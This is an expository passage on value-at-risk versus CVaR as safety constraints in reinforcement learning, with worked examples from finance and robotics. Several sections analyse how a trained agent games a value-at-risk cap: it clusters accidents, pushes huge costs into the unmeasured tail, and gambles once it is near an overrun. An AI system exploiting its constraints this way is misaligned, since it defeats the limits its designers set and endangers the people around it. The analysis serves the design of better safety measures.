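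Bankruptcy gives another reason for subadditivity. When the units of a group are liable for each other's losses, a surplus in one can cover a shortfall in another, so society can reasonably require less capital from the group than from the same units with firewalls between them.

The remaining reason to require subadditivity, and the one that matters most outside finance, is that it lets a supervisor control total risk through separate limits. For example, a supervisor may have an amount m of cash to cover two trading desks that each compute their own risk. If the measure is subadditive, the supervisor can set limits m₁ and m₂ that add up to m and let the desks work separately. As long as both desks stay within their limits, the risk of their combined position is at most m, whatever the relation between their trades. The same argument applies to a safety budget, which is also a limit on a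 total.

### The original counterexamples

Artzner and colleagues tested value-at-risk with two options on the same stock. One pays 1,000 if the stock ends above a high level, the other pays 1,000 if it ends below a low level, and each has a 0.8% probability of paying out. A seller receives a price of u for the high option and l for the low option.

A trader who sells two high options loses money on them with a probability of only 0.8%, so value-at-risk at the 99% level is −2u. The negative number means that the position needs no capital. For a trader who sells two low options, it is −2l. A third trader sells one of each. The stock can't end both high and low, so this trader has to pay 1,000 with probability 1.6%, and value-at-risk is 1,000 − u − l. The two halves of this position have risks of −u and −l when measured separately, so combining them adds 1,000 to the measured risk.

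The third position is also the average of the first two, so value-at-risk is not convex either. Artzner and colleagues considered this the worse defect, because a mixture of two acceptable positions can then be unacceptable. For a positively homogeneous risk measure such as value-at-risk, subadditivity and convexity are equivalent.

Their second case, which they credit to Claudio Albanese, concerns corporate bonds. An investor borrows 1,000,000 at zero interest and buys bonds that pay 2% and default with probability 1%. If the investor puts all the money into one company, the gain is 20,000 with probability 99%. If the investor splits it equally among 100 companies, two defaults cause a loss, because they cost 20,000 and the other 98 bonds earn 19,600. When the defaults are independent, the probability of two or more is about 26%.

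| Measure at the 95% level | One company | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | −20,000 | 10,600 |
| CVaR | 184,000 | about 15,200 |

Value-at-risk assigns zero risk to the investor who puts everything in one company and a positive risk to the investor who spreads the money across several. CVaR ranks the diversified portfolio as less risky.

### Two hazards in one episode

The same thing happens with safety costs. Suppose a policy has two independent hazards, each with a cost of 100 in 4% of episodes. At α = 0.95, each hazard alone has a value-at-risk of 0 and a CVaR of 80.

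Neither hazard occurs in 0.96², or 92.16%, of episodes. Exactly one occurs in 7.68%, and both occur in 0.16%. The probability of some cost is therefore 7.84%, which is more than 5%, and the value-at-risk of the total is 100. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 0.16% that cost 200 and another 4.84% that cost 100, so

CVaR_0.95 = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2.

This is well below 160, the sum of the separate CVaRs. If two engineers each checked one hazard against a value-at-risk cap of 25, both would report a risk of 0, but the finished robot's value-at-risk would be four times the cap.

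For two independent hazards with the same probability, value-at-risk at 0.95 violates subadditivity when that probability is between 2.53% and 5%. The range widens as the number of hazards grows, with the lower end falling to 0.51% for ten hazards and 0.051% for 100. Making each hazard rarer therefore doesn't solve the problem if the number of hazards also grows.

If the two hazards always occur in the same 4% of episodes, the mean cost is still 8, but the value-at-risk of the total falls to 0 while CVaR rises to 160. An agent that trains under a value-at-risk cap therefore has a reason to make its accidents coincide. A policy that takes two shortcuts violates the cap of 25 if one is dangerous only on ice and the other only in crowds, but satisfies it if both are dangerous on the same icy days, even though one bad day then costs 200.

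### Splitting a budget

In safe reinforcement learning, a single policy usually produces all of the cost, so there is no merger. But the designer can still write the cumulative cost as a sum of parts, C = C₁ + … + C_N, where each part belongs to a hazard, a subtask or a time step. Applying the axiom repeatedly gives

ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C₁) + … + ρ(C_N).

If the designer splits d into a budget for each part, a policy that keeps every part within its budget also satisfies ρ(C) ≤ d. One team can work on collisions and another on falls, and neither needs to know how often the two happen together. The guarantee assumes that each team measures its part under the robot's final policy. If carrying a load changes how the robot drives, testing it without a load gives the wrong C₁.

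Value-at-risk can violate subadditivity when an episode is split into time steps. Suppose an episode has 100 independent steps, each with a 0.1% probability of a loss of 100 and no loss otherwise. At the 95% level, each step has a value-at-risk of 0. But the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the value-at-risk of the whole episode is 100. Even a cap of 0 on each step's value-at-risk at this level would allow this episode.

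The CVaR of each step is 0.001 × 100/0.05 = 2, and the 100 steps add up to 200. The true CVaR of the episode is 109.6, which follows from the minimisation formula with t = 100. The expected excess over 100 is the mean cost of 10 minus 100 times the 9.52% probability of an accident, or about 0.48, and 100 + 0.48/0.05 = 109.6. The guarantee therefore holds but is loose. With a budget of 150 for the episode and 1.5 for each step, the policy exceeds the budget at every step even though it stays within the budget for the whole episode.

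The bound has to be this large because the individual steps give no information about how accidents cluster. If all 100 accidents happened in the same 0.1% of episodes, each step would look the same as before, but the true CVaR would be 0.001 × 10,000/0.05 = 200. The bound is loose because it must also cover this case.

For accidents this rare, a step's CVaR is its mean cost divided by 0.05. CVaR budgets for single steps therefore work like a stricter cap on the mean, as Lee and colleagues' per-step CVaR does when costs are 0 or 1.

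Subadditivity also closes a loophole like the one the trader with two accounts used. An operator whose robot fails a chance constraint over 100 steps could split each run into two 50-step episodes. Only 4.9% of episodes would then have an accident, so each episode would meet the constraint, although the robot behaves as before. Under CVaR, each half scores 100. If the operator must also divide the budget between the halves, splitting the run can't turn a failure into a pass, because the halves' scores never add up to less than the score of the whole run.

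### Splitting a chance constraint

Designers who prefer chance constraints can split them too, using Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace one constraint on a whole set of conditions with separate constraints whose allowed violation probabilities add up to the original allowance. Engineers call this risk allocation, an idea that *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces to Ono and Williams. In that paper, the planner chooses the shares of the allowance to minimise cost, so a narrow passage can get a larger share than an open field.

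The method extends to costs of any size. If C exceeds d, then at least one part must exceed its own budget, so

P(C > d) ≤ P(C₁ > d₁) + … + P(C_N > d_N).

The designer thus has to divide the allowed 5% as well as the budget. Over 100 steps, an equal division leaves each step 0.05%, so each step's cap must apply to value-at-risk at level 0.9995. A step with an accident probability of 0.1% correctly fails that test. Value-at-risk can therefore support decentralised limits, but only at stricter levels than the one used for the total.

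How much this costs depends on whether accidents cluster. The table compares two policies whose steps, taken one at a time, are identical.

| 100 steps, each costing 100 with probability 0.1% | Probability of any accident | Sum of step probabilities | CVaR of the total | Sum of step CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 9.5% | 10% | 109.6 | 200 |
| All accidents in the same episodes | 0.1% | 10% | 200 | 200 |

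When accidents are scattered, Boole's inequality is nearly exact, while the CVaR bound is almost twice the true value. The CVaR bound is exact for clustered accidents, but Boole's inequality overstates the probability a hundredfold. Clustering is common in control because a robot that leaves its lane usually stays outside it for a while, and each step outside adds to the sum in Boole's inequality. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) describes approximations based on Boole's inequality as conservative, especially over long horizons.

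An algorithm with access to whole episodes can avoid the approximation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a flag to the state that is 1 while the system has stayed safe and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation, and it assigns a cost of 1 to the step where the flag drops. An episode can have only one first violation, so the expected total cost is exactly the probability of ever violating the constraint. For the independent steps above, the expected cost at step t is 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1), and the 100 terms add up to 9.5%.

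That works when safety means staying out of forbidden states. When safety means keeping a cumulative cost within a budget, the agent has to remember more than a single flag, for example how much of the budget it has used. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) covers this case, with a separate cost, budget and allowed violation probability for each constraint, and lets the policy depend on quantities like the budget used as well as on the current state.

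The same method works for CVaR, because an algorithm that keeps a running total can estimate the risk of C directly. So a single learner that trains on complete episodes doesn't need subadditivity to enforce a cap. Subadditivity becomes useful when nobody can measure the total because different people build, test or certify the parts.

### Costs that cannot occur separately

Majumdar and Pavone explain the axiom with two robots, or two subtasks of one robot. The deposit for running both together should be no larger than the sum of the separate deposits, because one robot hedges against the other's failure. They describe the working robot as making up for the loss, but the inequality does not require this. It adds the two costs without assuming that one robot takes over the other's work. The combined risk can be lower only because the two robots' worst outcomes need not occur together.

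Majumdar and Pavone doubt that this reading makes sense everywhere. Their example is a humanoid robot with one cost, C₁, for tilting its torso away from the vertical and another, C₂, for turning its gaze away from a target. The robot can't incur these costs in separate runs, so ρ(C₁) + ρ(C₂) doesn't correspond to any option it has. They ask whether designers should drop subadditivity and comonotone additivity for such tasks. They also suggest that both axioms may be irrelevant to low-level control, where diversification may be impossible.

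This doubt undermines some of the four financial reasons more than others. Nobody can register the torso and the gaze as separate robots to get a smaller deposit, and one can't go bankrupt without the other. The argument from separate limits doesn't require the two to operate separately. An engineer can record both parts of the cost from the same episodes, so ρ(C₁) is the risk of one column in the log. If the risk of each column stays within its limit, the total risk stays within the budget. But an engineer with both columns can add them up and compute ρ(C) exactly, which makes the subadditivity bound unnecessary.

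A value-at-risk cap also affects learning. If a humanoid can't avoid failing sometimes, the cap rewards it for having its torso and gaze fail in the same episodes, whereas CVaR does not. Few designers would want this, since a robot that tips over while looking away can't see where it is falling.

### Adding costs and randomising between policies

Convexity in the cost concerns the average λC + (1−λ)C′, which contains a fraction of each cost in every outcome. A robot that flips a coin before each episode to choose between two policies instead incurs all of C or all of C′ in any one episode. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, call the first an outcome mixture and the second a probabilistic mixture. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) uses variance to show that the two can have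 opposite effects, since holding some of each of two random losses reduces variability, while throwing a die to choose between two models increases it.

CVaR also treats the two kinds of mixture in opposite ways. Set α = 0.9 and the budget at 100. A steady policy costs 100 in every episode. A risky policy costs 200 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 100, so both meet the cap. A robot that flips a fair coin between them costs 200 in 2.5% of episodes, 100 in 50% and nothing in 47.5%. Its worst 10% of episodes are the 2.5% that cost 200 and another 7.5% that cost 100, so

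CVaR_0.9 = (0.025 × 200 + 0.075 × 100)/0.1 = 125.

The coin flip violates a cap that both policies meet. Föllmer and Weber state more generally that the set of cost distributions CVaR accepts is not convex, even though CVaR is convex in the cost.

Two robots, one following each policy, don't have this problem. Their total cost is 300 in 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, which gives a CVaR of 200, or 100 per robot. Subadditivity is a condition on sums of costs, so it applies to the two robots' total but not to a single robot that picks one of the policies by coin flip.

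The minimisation formula explains the increase. For a fixed t, the expression t + E[(C−t)+]/(1−α) is an expected value plus a constant, so a coin flip between two policies gives the average of their values. But CVaR is the smallest value over all t, and the two policies may need different values of t. The steady policy reaches its minimum of 100 only at t = 100, and the risky one only at t = 0, but the mixture has to use the same t for both. At t = 100 the steady policy scores 100 and the risky one 150, an average of 125, and no other t gives a lower average. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that a minimum of functions that are linear in the probability distribution is concave in it. The CVaR of a random choice between policies is therefore never lower than the average of their separate CVaRs.

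For a chance constraint at a fixed budget, the calculation is simpler. If the robot follows the first policy with probability λ and the second otherwise, then

P(C > d) = λP(C₁ > d) + (1−λ)P(C₂ > d),

where C₁ and C₂ are now the costs of the two policies. If both probabilities on the right are at most 1−α, so is their average. In the example, the steady policy never exceeds 100, the risky one does so in 5% of episodes, and the coin flip does so in 2.5%, well within the allowed 10%.

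This holds for the constraint, not for value-at-risk itself. Value-at-risk is 100 for the steady policy, 0 for the risky one, and 100 for the coin flip between them, which is above the average of 50. A coin flip can also bring value-at-risk below the average. A policy with a cost of 100 in 12% of episodes has a value-at-risk of 100 at the 90% level. Choosing at random between it and a harmless policy lowers the probability to 6% and value-at-risk to 0. Shapiro and Li make the same point with a cost that is either 0 or 1. As the probability of a 1 grows, value-at-risk jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so it is not concave in the distribution. CVaR instead rises in a straight line and then levels off.

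### What randomising means for training

Learning algorithms often produce policies that choose actions at random, so these mixtures arise in practice. They also affect how an algorithm can enforce a cap. A common method subtracts λ times the safety cost from the reward and adjusts λ until the constraint holds. This method can find the constrained optimum if the reward and the constraint are both linear under mixing and at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Cordiano and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their chance constraint, because the flag turns it into an ordinary expected cost.

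A CVaR cap on the cumulative cost is linear in this way only for a fixed t. The policies that satisfy it form a union of sets, one for each t. A robot can switch at random between policies in the same set and still meet the cap, but mixing policies from different sets may break it, as happens with the steady and the risky policy. Lee and colleagues use the fixed-t structure for their constraint on the cost of a random step, and prove that their penalty method is exact if the room-to-spare condition holds in a range of t around the best one. They report that earlier work with CVaR constraints on the cumulative cost had not established a meaningful relation between the penalised problem and the original one.

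Schmid and colleagues prove that, under a chance constraint on staying in a safe set over a finite horizon, a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal. The controller picks one of them at random before it starts and keeps it throughout. With an allowed violation probability of 5%, it could choose with equal probability between a fast policy that fails in 8% of runs and a slow one that fails in 2%. The mixture meets the constraint, but in half of the runs the robot follows a policy that would violate it on its own. Schmid and colleagues call such policies potentially "controversial" for a different reason: if every safe action does badly on the control objective, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to violate safety. Cordiano and colleagues show that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible, so designers do not always need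 to randomise.

When the aim is to minimise CVaR, choosing at random between two policies never helps, because concavity means that the random choice has a CVaR at least as high as that of the better policy. *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* gives the general condition. If the probability distribution is known, deterministic decisions are optimal for any measure under which a random choice is never less risky than its least risky option. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that a risk-seeking agent, which maximises CVaR, may have to randomise in one state, but an agent that minimises CVaR does not.

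Whether the extra 25 in the coin-flip example is a flaw in CVaR depends on when someone judges the risk. Before the toss, the robot faces a wider spread of costs than under either policy, but after the toss it follows a policy that meets the cap. Blier-Wong and colleagues defend the increase as a reasonable aversion to random assignment and show that money can remove it. Suppose two institutions toss a coin to decide who bears the steady cost and who bears the risky one, and agree in advance that whoever draws the risky cost pays the other 50. Each then faces a cost of 50 with probability 97.5% and 250 with probability 2.5%, which has a CVaR of 50 + 200 × 0.025/0.1 = 100, the average of the separate CVaRs. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that such a payment can always bring CVaR arbitrarily close to the average, and that value-at-risk lacks this property. When the costs are near misses, no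 such payment is possible, so the extra 25 remains.

For some coherent measures, a coin flip between two policies that meet a cap also meets it. Föllmer and Weber describe a 2006 theorem of Weber that characterises, under mild conditions, the law-invariant measures for which a random choice between two acceptable costs is acceptable and a random choice between two unacceptable ones is unacceptable. Every such measure is defined by comparing an expected loss E[ℓ(C − m)] with a threshold, where ℓ is an increasing loss function. The coherent ones are the expectiles, for which ℓ consists of two straight lines, the steeper one for costs above m. An expectile is the number m at which the average excess above m, multiplied by a factor k of at least 1, equals the average shortfall below m. With k = 19, the steady and the risky policy both have an expectile of 100. So does the coin flip between them,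 because its average excess above 100 is 2.5 and its average shortfall is 47.5, which is 19 times as much.

Value-at-risk fits the same description, with a loss function that is 0 up to m and 1 above it. As with any loss function, the expected loss is linear in the distribution, so a coin flip between two options that each satisfy a chance constraint also satisfies it. But value-at-risk is not convex in the cost, because a measure of this type is convex only if its loss function is, and a step function is not convex.

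## Value-at-risk and the size of the worst outcomes

Value-at-risk does not depend on how large the costs above the quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with a robot choosing between two random costs. The second is 0.01 lower than the first in the middle outcome but far higher in the last.

| | 40% of episodes | 40% of episodes | 20% of episodes | VaR at 0.7 | CVaR at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
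| First cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Second cost | 1 | 1.99 | 10¹⁰ | 1.99 | about 6.7 × 10⁹ |

A robot that minimises value-at-risk at any level above 40%, up to and including 80%, accepts a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion to save 0.01. At higher levels the ranking reverses, but we can construct a similar example for any level α by giving the worst outcome a probability below 1−α.

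This objection doesn't involve adding two costs, so it is separate from the failure of subadditivity. Monotonicity doesn't rule out the problem either. If the last cost in the first row rises from 3 to 10¹⁰, value-at-risk stays at 2, and monotonicity only requires that it not fall.

Subadditivity does rule out this kind of indifference for law-invariant measures, though. The second cost can be written as five equally likely outcomes, with costs 1, 1, 1.99, 1.99 and 10¹⁰. Shifting this list cyclically by zero to four places gives five costs with the same distribution and therefore the same risk. Their sum is just over 10¹⁰ in every outcome, so by subadditivity five times the risk is at least that sum. The risk is therefore at least the mean, which is just over 2 × 10⁹. The first cost never exceeds 3, so its risk is at most 3. Every law-invariant coherent measure therefore prefers the first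 cost.

### What an optimiser does with the uncounted tail

A risk measure that leaves out part of the distribution does more harm as a constraint than as a description, because an agent that maximises reward under the constraint will shift its losses into the part the measure leaves out.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost budget of 25 and a value-at-risk cap at the 95% level, and the roads are icy on 5% of days. On dry days the robot can do its job at a cost of 25. On icy days it can stay within 25 only by driving very slowly, which loses most of the reward, while driving at normal speed costs 500. The cap lets the robot exceed the budget in 5% of episodes, and it gains the most reward by using that allowance on the icy days, so it drives at normal speed every day. Its value-at-risk is 25, its CVaR is 500, and its mean cost is 48.75, so even a cap of 25 on the mean would have ruled out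 this policy.

The constraint also stops discouraging further costs within an episode once the total has exceeded the budget. An algorithm that enforces a chance constraint through a penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of any episode with C > d. If costs are never negative, an agent whose total has reached 26 can't get back under the budget, and adding another 500 doesn't increase the penalty. With a CVaR constraint the penalty is λ(C − t)+/(1−α), so every further unit of cost above t adds λ/(1−α) to the penalty.

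An agent that cares only about the probability of overrunning its budget has an incentive to gamble when it is close to an overrun. Suppose it has 5 units left and two ways to finish. The careful route always uses 6 units. A shortcut uses none half of the time and 500 the other half. The agent takes the shortcut because it halves the probability of an overrun.

An agent can only react to an overrun if it knows its running total. A policy that sees only the physical state can still see the ice, but it cannot tell that it has passed the budget. The methods from the previous section that track how much of the budget the agent has used also give it what it needs to exploit the constraint.

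Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, derived the same behaviour for an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date and must keep that wealth at or above a floor with probability at least α. The market sells insurance against every state of the world. In good states, the optimal plan is close to that of an investor with no such limit. In intermediate states, the investor buys just enough insurance to end at the floor. In the worst states, the investor buys none, because insurance against them is the most expensive. These uninsured states have a total probability of exactly 1−α, whatever the investor's preferences or starting wealth.

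The investor pays for insurance in the middling states with wealth from other states, including the worst ones, and so loses more in the worst states than without the limit. The distribution of final wealth also has a gap just below the floor, so an investor who ends below the floor ends well below it. Before the final date, when the market has fallen far enough that a breach is likely but not certain, the investor holds more stock than an unconstrained one, because a rise might still bring wealth back to the floor.

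For the parameter values that Basak and Shapiro tabulated, an investor under a value-at-risk limit lost between 101% and 110% as much in the worst states as an unconstrained investor. Those losses were often two to ten times as large as those of an investor who had to limit the expected size of the loss, valued at market prices. That alternative limit works better because it takes the size of losses into account, although it fails translation invariance and so isn't coherent.

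In a later model that allows for sudden jumps in prices, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the investor moves towards insuring every state, which eases the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that investors with value-at-risk limits tend to calm the market as a whole, but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses.

A robot can't buy insurance against each state separately, and a learning algorithm may not find the optimal plan. But caution works like insurance, because the robot gives up reward to limit its losses. A value-at-risk constraint lets losses exceed the limit with probability 1−α, and the robot gains the most by using that allowance where caution would sacrifice the most reward. The constraint therefore creates an incentive to skip caution in those states, even if a particular agent only partly follows it.

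Artzner and colleagues gave an example in which two agents meet a quantile requirement by making a trade that leaves both worse off. This can happen with only three outcomes. Two robots each face a loss of 100 in two kinds of emergency, and each kind happens in 3% of episodes. They then swap some duties, so that each has a loss of 120 in one kind of emergency and 80 in the other.

| | 94% of episodes | 3% of episodes | 3% of episodes | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
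|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot before the swap | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First robot after the swap | 0 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 104 |
| Second robot after the swap | 0 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 104 |

The two robots together cost 200 in either emergency, both before and after the swap. With a budget of 90, both fail the value-at-risk test before the swap and pass it afterwards, although the swap only makes each robot's costs more uneven. CVaR goes up slightly.

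### Catastrophes of a single size

Defenders of value-at-risk can reply that the size of the loss doesn't matter in some safety problems. If all that matters is whether a robot hits a person, the probability of a collision is the only thing to limit, and a chance constraint limits it directly.

CVaR adds nothing in this case. For a catastrophe that costs M with probability p ≤ 1−α, CVaR is pM/(1−α), the expected cost divided by 1−α. The cap CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, with d below M, is therefore equivalent to the chance constraint p ≤ d(1−α)/M. A designer who wants the 1.25% limit that a budget of 25 gave for the single hazard could set it directly, without deciding what a collision costs.

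Few catastrophes have only one size. A binary collision flag treats a collision at walking pace the same as one at full speed, so an agent that has to accept some collisions has no reason to prefer the slow ones. Replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR constraint on the flag doesn't help, because the designer discarded the difference in severity when defining the cost. The episode also has to end at the first collision. Otherwise, the agent has already exceeded its budget and a second collision adds no penalty.

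So this defence is sound when the episode stops at the event and all such events are about equally bad. Otherwise, it shifts the problem from the risk measure to the definition of the cost.

### Normal costs and heavy tails

Another defence is that the textbook failures of value-at-risk come from artificial distributions. For a normal cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

VaR_α(C) = μ + zσ,

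where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so for jointly normal costs value-at-risk is subadditive whenever z ≥ 0, i.e. at every level from the median upwards.

Ignoring severity also causes no problem when costs are normally distributed. At α = 0.95, value-at-risk is μ + 1.64σ and CVaR is μ + 2.06σ, which is about the value-at-risk at α = 0.98. A cap on CVaR at α = 0.95 therefore accepts nearly the same normal cost distributions as the same cap on value-at-risk at α = 0.98. Energy use or wear, summed over many steps, may be close to normal, but collision counts are not.

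Financial losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) concluded that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives the theorem behind this, which covers costs with power-law tails. A cost C has such a tail if P(C > x) shrinks roughly like x^(−κ), where a smaller tail index κ means a heavier tail. If two costs jointly have power-law tails with κ > 1, and their dependence meets a technical condition, value-at-risk is subadditive at levels close enough to 1.

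Their example with two independent costs shows the role of the tail index κ. If P(C > x) = x^(−κ) for x ≥ 1, the value-at-risk of each cost is (1−α)^(−1/κ). Far out in the tail, the sum is large almost only when one of the costs is large, so the probability of exceeding x roughly doubles, and the value-at-risk of the sum is about 2^(1/κ) times that of one cost. Subadditivity requires this factor to be at most 2. It is 1.41 for κ = 2 but 4 for κ = 0.5, where the value-at-risk of the sum is twice the sum of the separate values-at-risk. But when κ is below 1, the mean is infinite, so CVaR is also infinite and can't serve as an alternative. Most financial returns seem to have κ above 1, while insurance losses have κ around 1.

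The theorem does not cover rare accidents at ordinary confidence levels. Daníelsson and colleagues consider two independent assets with standard normal returns, each of which also suffers a shock of −10 with probability 0.9%. At the 99% level, each asset has a value-at-risk of 3.1, and a portfolio of both has 9.8. They say the example is especially relevant to credit risk, where the shock is a default. A robot with a small chance of a crash on top of ordinary wear has the same kind of cost distribution.

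Estimates of value-at-risk may also violate subadditivity even when the true values satisfy it, because with few observations the estimate of an extreme quantile is one of the largest data points, whose position is very uncertain. Daníelsson and colleagues found that fitting a power law to the tail removes most of these violations.

Even where the theorem applies, it addresses only the objection that value-at-risk is not subadditive. For the power-law cost above, CVaR is κ/(κ−1) times value-at-risk. This ratio is 1.5 when κ = 3 and 11 when κ = 1.1, so two policies that just meet the same value-at-risk cap can differ sevenfold in their average cost when the cap is exceeded.

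### Robustness to errors in the data

Nobody knows the distribution of costs, so in practice a risk figure is an estimate from data. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, argue that this favours value-at-risk. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio and computed both measures at the 99% level from the raw data. Value-at-risk was 8.9 million dollars and CVaR 9.3 million. They then added one scenario and varied its size. Value-at-risk hardly changed however large the extra loss was, while CVaR kept rising in proportion to it, because CVaR at this level averages only about ten scenarios. An extra loss of 20 million displaces one of about 9 million, which raises the average by roughly 1.1 million, or 12%.

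The general result of Cont and colleagues uses the definition of robustness from robust statistics, under which an estimator is robust if a small change in the distribution that generates the data always leads to a small change in the distribution of the estimate, for all large samples. The empirical quantile, which estimates value-at-risk, is robust at any distribution where the true quantile is unique. The corresponding estimator of CVaR, or of any other coherent measure that averages quantiles with weights, is not robust at any distribution. Cont and colleagues call this a conflict between subadditivity and robustness. They also report that Heyde, Kou and Peng argue for requiring subadditivity only for comonotone costs, which rise and fall together, a weaker condition that value-at-risk meets.

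I think two features of Cont and colleagues' own analysis weaken the case.

The estimation method matters as much as the measure. If an analyst estimates value-at-risk by fitting a normal distribution, one extreme observation shifts the estimate in proportion to the square of the observation's size. The estimate is therefore more sensitive to outliers than a CVaR estimate computed from the raw data. Averaging the quantiles only up to a second level just short of 1 is a small change that makes CVaR robust. If the share left out is smaller than one observation in the sample, this trimmed average is indistinguishable from ordinary CVaR on that sample.

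A safety engineer may not want this kind of robustness. It protects against recording errors, where a single false entry shouldn't move the result. In a log of robot episodes, a single enormous cost is more likely to be a real crash. That crash is the most important entry in the log, yet it hardly changes the estimate.

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, object that such comparisons apply both measures to the same position. Once a regulator chooses a measure, people choose their positions to do well on it. Embrechts et al. therefore ask whether the best position according to a slightly wrong model has a true risk close to the risk the model gave.

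Optimising value-at-risk does not give a robust position in any of the three investment problems the paper studies. When the size of the position has no limit, the investor can lower value-at-risk indefinitely, so no best position exists. When the loss has to lie between 0 and a maximum m, the best position under mild conditions has loss m with probability exactly 1−α and a constant smaller loss in all other states. A slight increase in the probability of loss m therefore makes value-at-risk jump to m. The paper finds that positions optimised for CVaR are generally robust.

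The robot on the icy road has the same weakness. It satisfied its cap of 25 because the designer's simulator had ice on 5% of days. If the true figure is 5.1%, its value-at-risk is 500. By contrast, a policy with a 1.25% chance of a cost of 100 has a CVaR of 25, and the same 2% relative increase in probability raises its CVaR to 25.5. A value-at-risk estimate may be robust for an untuned policy, but training under the cap moves the policy to the point where the estimate is most fragile.

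### Scoring and backtesting

Value-at-risk is elicitable, meaning that there is a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true value-at-risk. For a forecast v and an actual cost c, the penalty is α(c − v) if the cost is above the forecast and (1−α)(v − c) if it is below. At α = 0.95, the penalty per unit of error is 19 times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, and the expected penalty is lowest when v is the 95% quantile. Anyone can then rank two forecasters or models by their average penalty on the same data.

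Gneiting proved in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable, and the coin flip from the previous section shows why. An expected score is linear in the probability distribution, so if a forecast of 100 gets the best expected score for both the steady policy and the risky one, it also gets the best expected score for the coin flip between them. But the coin flip has a CVaR of 125, so no scoring rule can give the correct CVaR the best expected score in all three cases.

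Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that value-at-risk and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. The coin flip does not rule this out, because the steady and the risky policy have the same CVaR but different values-at-risk, 100 for the steady policy and 0 for the risky one. If two costs have the same value-at-risk and the same CVaR, any random choice between them also has those values.

For a learning algorithm, this mostly affects how it trains its cost estimate. It can use the quantile scoring rule as a loss function to estimate many quantiles, then average the upper ones to get CVaR.

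Checking a limit after the fact, which banks call backtesting, is also simpler for value-at-risk. At the 99% level, a bank expects losses to exceed the forecast on 2 or 3 of 250 trading days, so it can check the forecast by counting the days when they do. A robot's chance constraint can be checked the same way. If the true probability of an overrun were 5% or more, the chance of 59 test episodes without one would be below 5%, so 59 such episodes are reasonable evidence that the robot meets a 5% constraint.

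Testing a CVaR limit takes more data than testing a value-at-risk limit, and it requires an assumption about the worst case. Suppose no episode can cost more than 500 and the budget is 25. If every test episode had zero cost, the tester can be sure that CVaR at 0.95 is within the budget only by showing that the probability of any cost is at most 0.25%. This takes 1,197 zero-cost episodes at the same standard. Without a maximum cost, no number of zero-cost episodes is enough. Value-at-risk needs only 59, which is a real advantage in testing, but it needs so few because it doesn't measure how large an overrun would be.

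Regulators have faced the same difficulty. Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation* quotes a consultation question about obstacles to moving from value-at-risk to CVaR, "including any challenges in delivering robust backtesting". Under the Basel market-risk rules, banks compute capital from CVaR at the 97.5% level, but supervisors check their models by counting breaches of value-at-risk forecasts. For a normally distributed loss, CVaR at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and value-at-risk at 99%, the old standard, is 2.33, so the change matters mainly for losses with heavier tails. For insurance, Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists value-at-risk as the measure in the European Union's Solvency II and CVaR as the measure in the Swiss Solvency Test.

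### A value-at-risk constraint in recent reinforcement learning

These arguments were well known when Tangri and Calliess chose a value-at-risk constraint in 2026. They had in mind applications where an agent cannot be deployed unless the probability of a costly, catastrophic failure is bounded. Their examples are a margin call (a broker's demand for more collateral) and the destruction of a robot's physical components. Both are close to yes-or-no events, where the case for a chance constraint is strongest.

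Their other reason is that CVaR estimates are unstable when overruns are rare. At the 99% level, one episode in a hundred determines how the algorithm adjusts the policy. Counting overruns directly has the same weakness, because most batches contain hardly any.

The constraint they actually enforce, however, is much stricter than value-at-risk. Their bound, the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations at the 95% level, is the highest value-at-risk that any cost with that mean and variance can have and, as they point out, also the highest CVaR. Every policy that meets their constraint therefore meets the CVaR constraint with the same budget, and the agent can't hide enormous costs in the worst 5% of episodes, because those costs would raise the variance. The drawback is that fewer policies meet the constraint. The bound isn't robust in Cont and colleagues' sense either, since a standard deviation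 is very sensitive to a single extreme episode, but it is stable in another sense, because it uses every episode in the batch.

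## Coherent risk as the worst expected cost over a set of models

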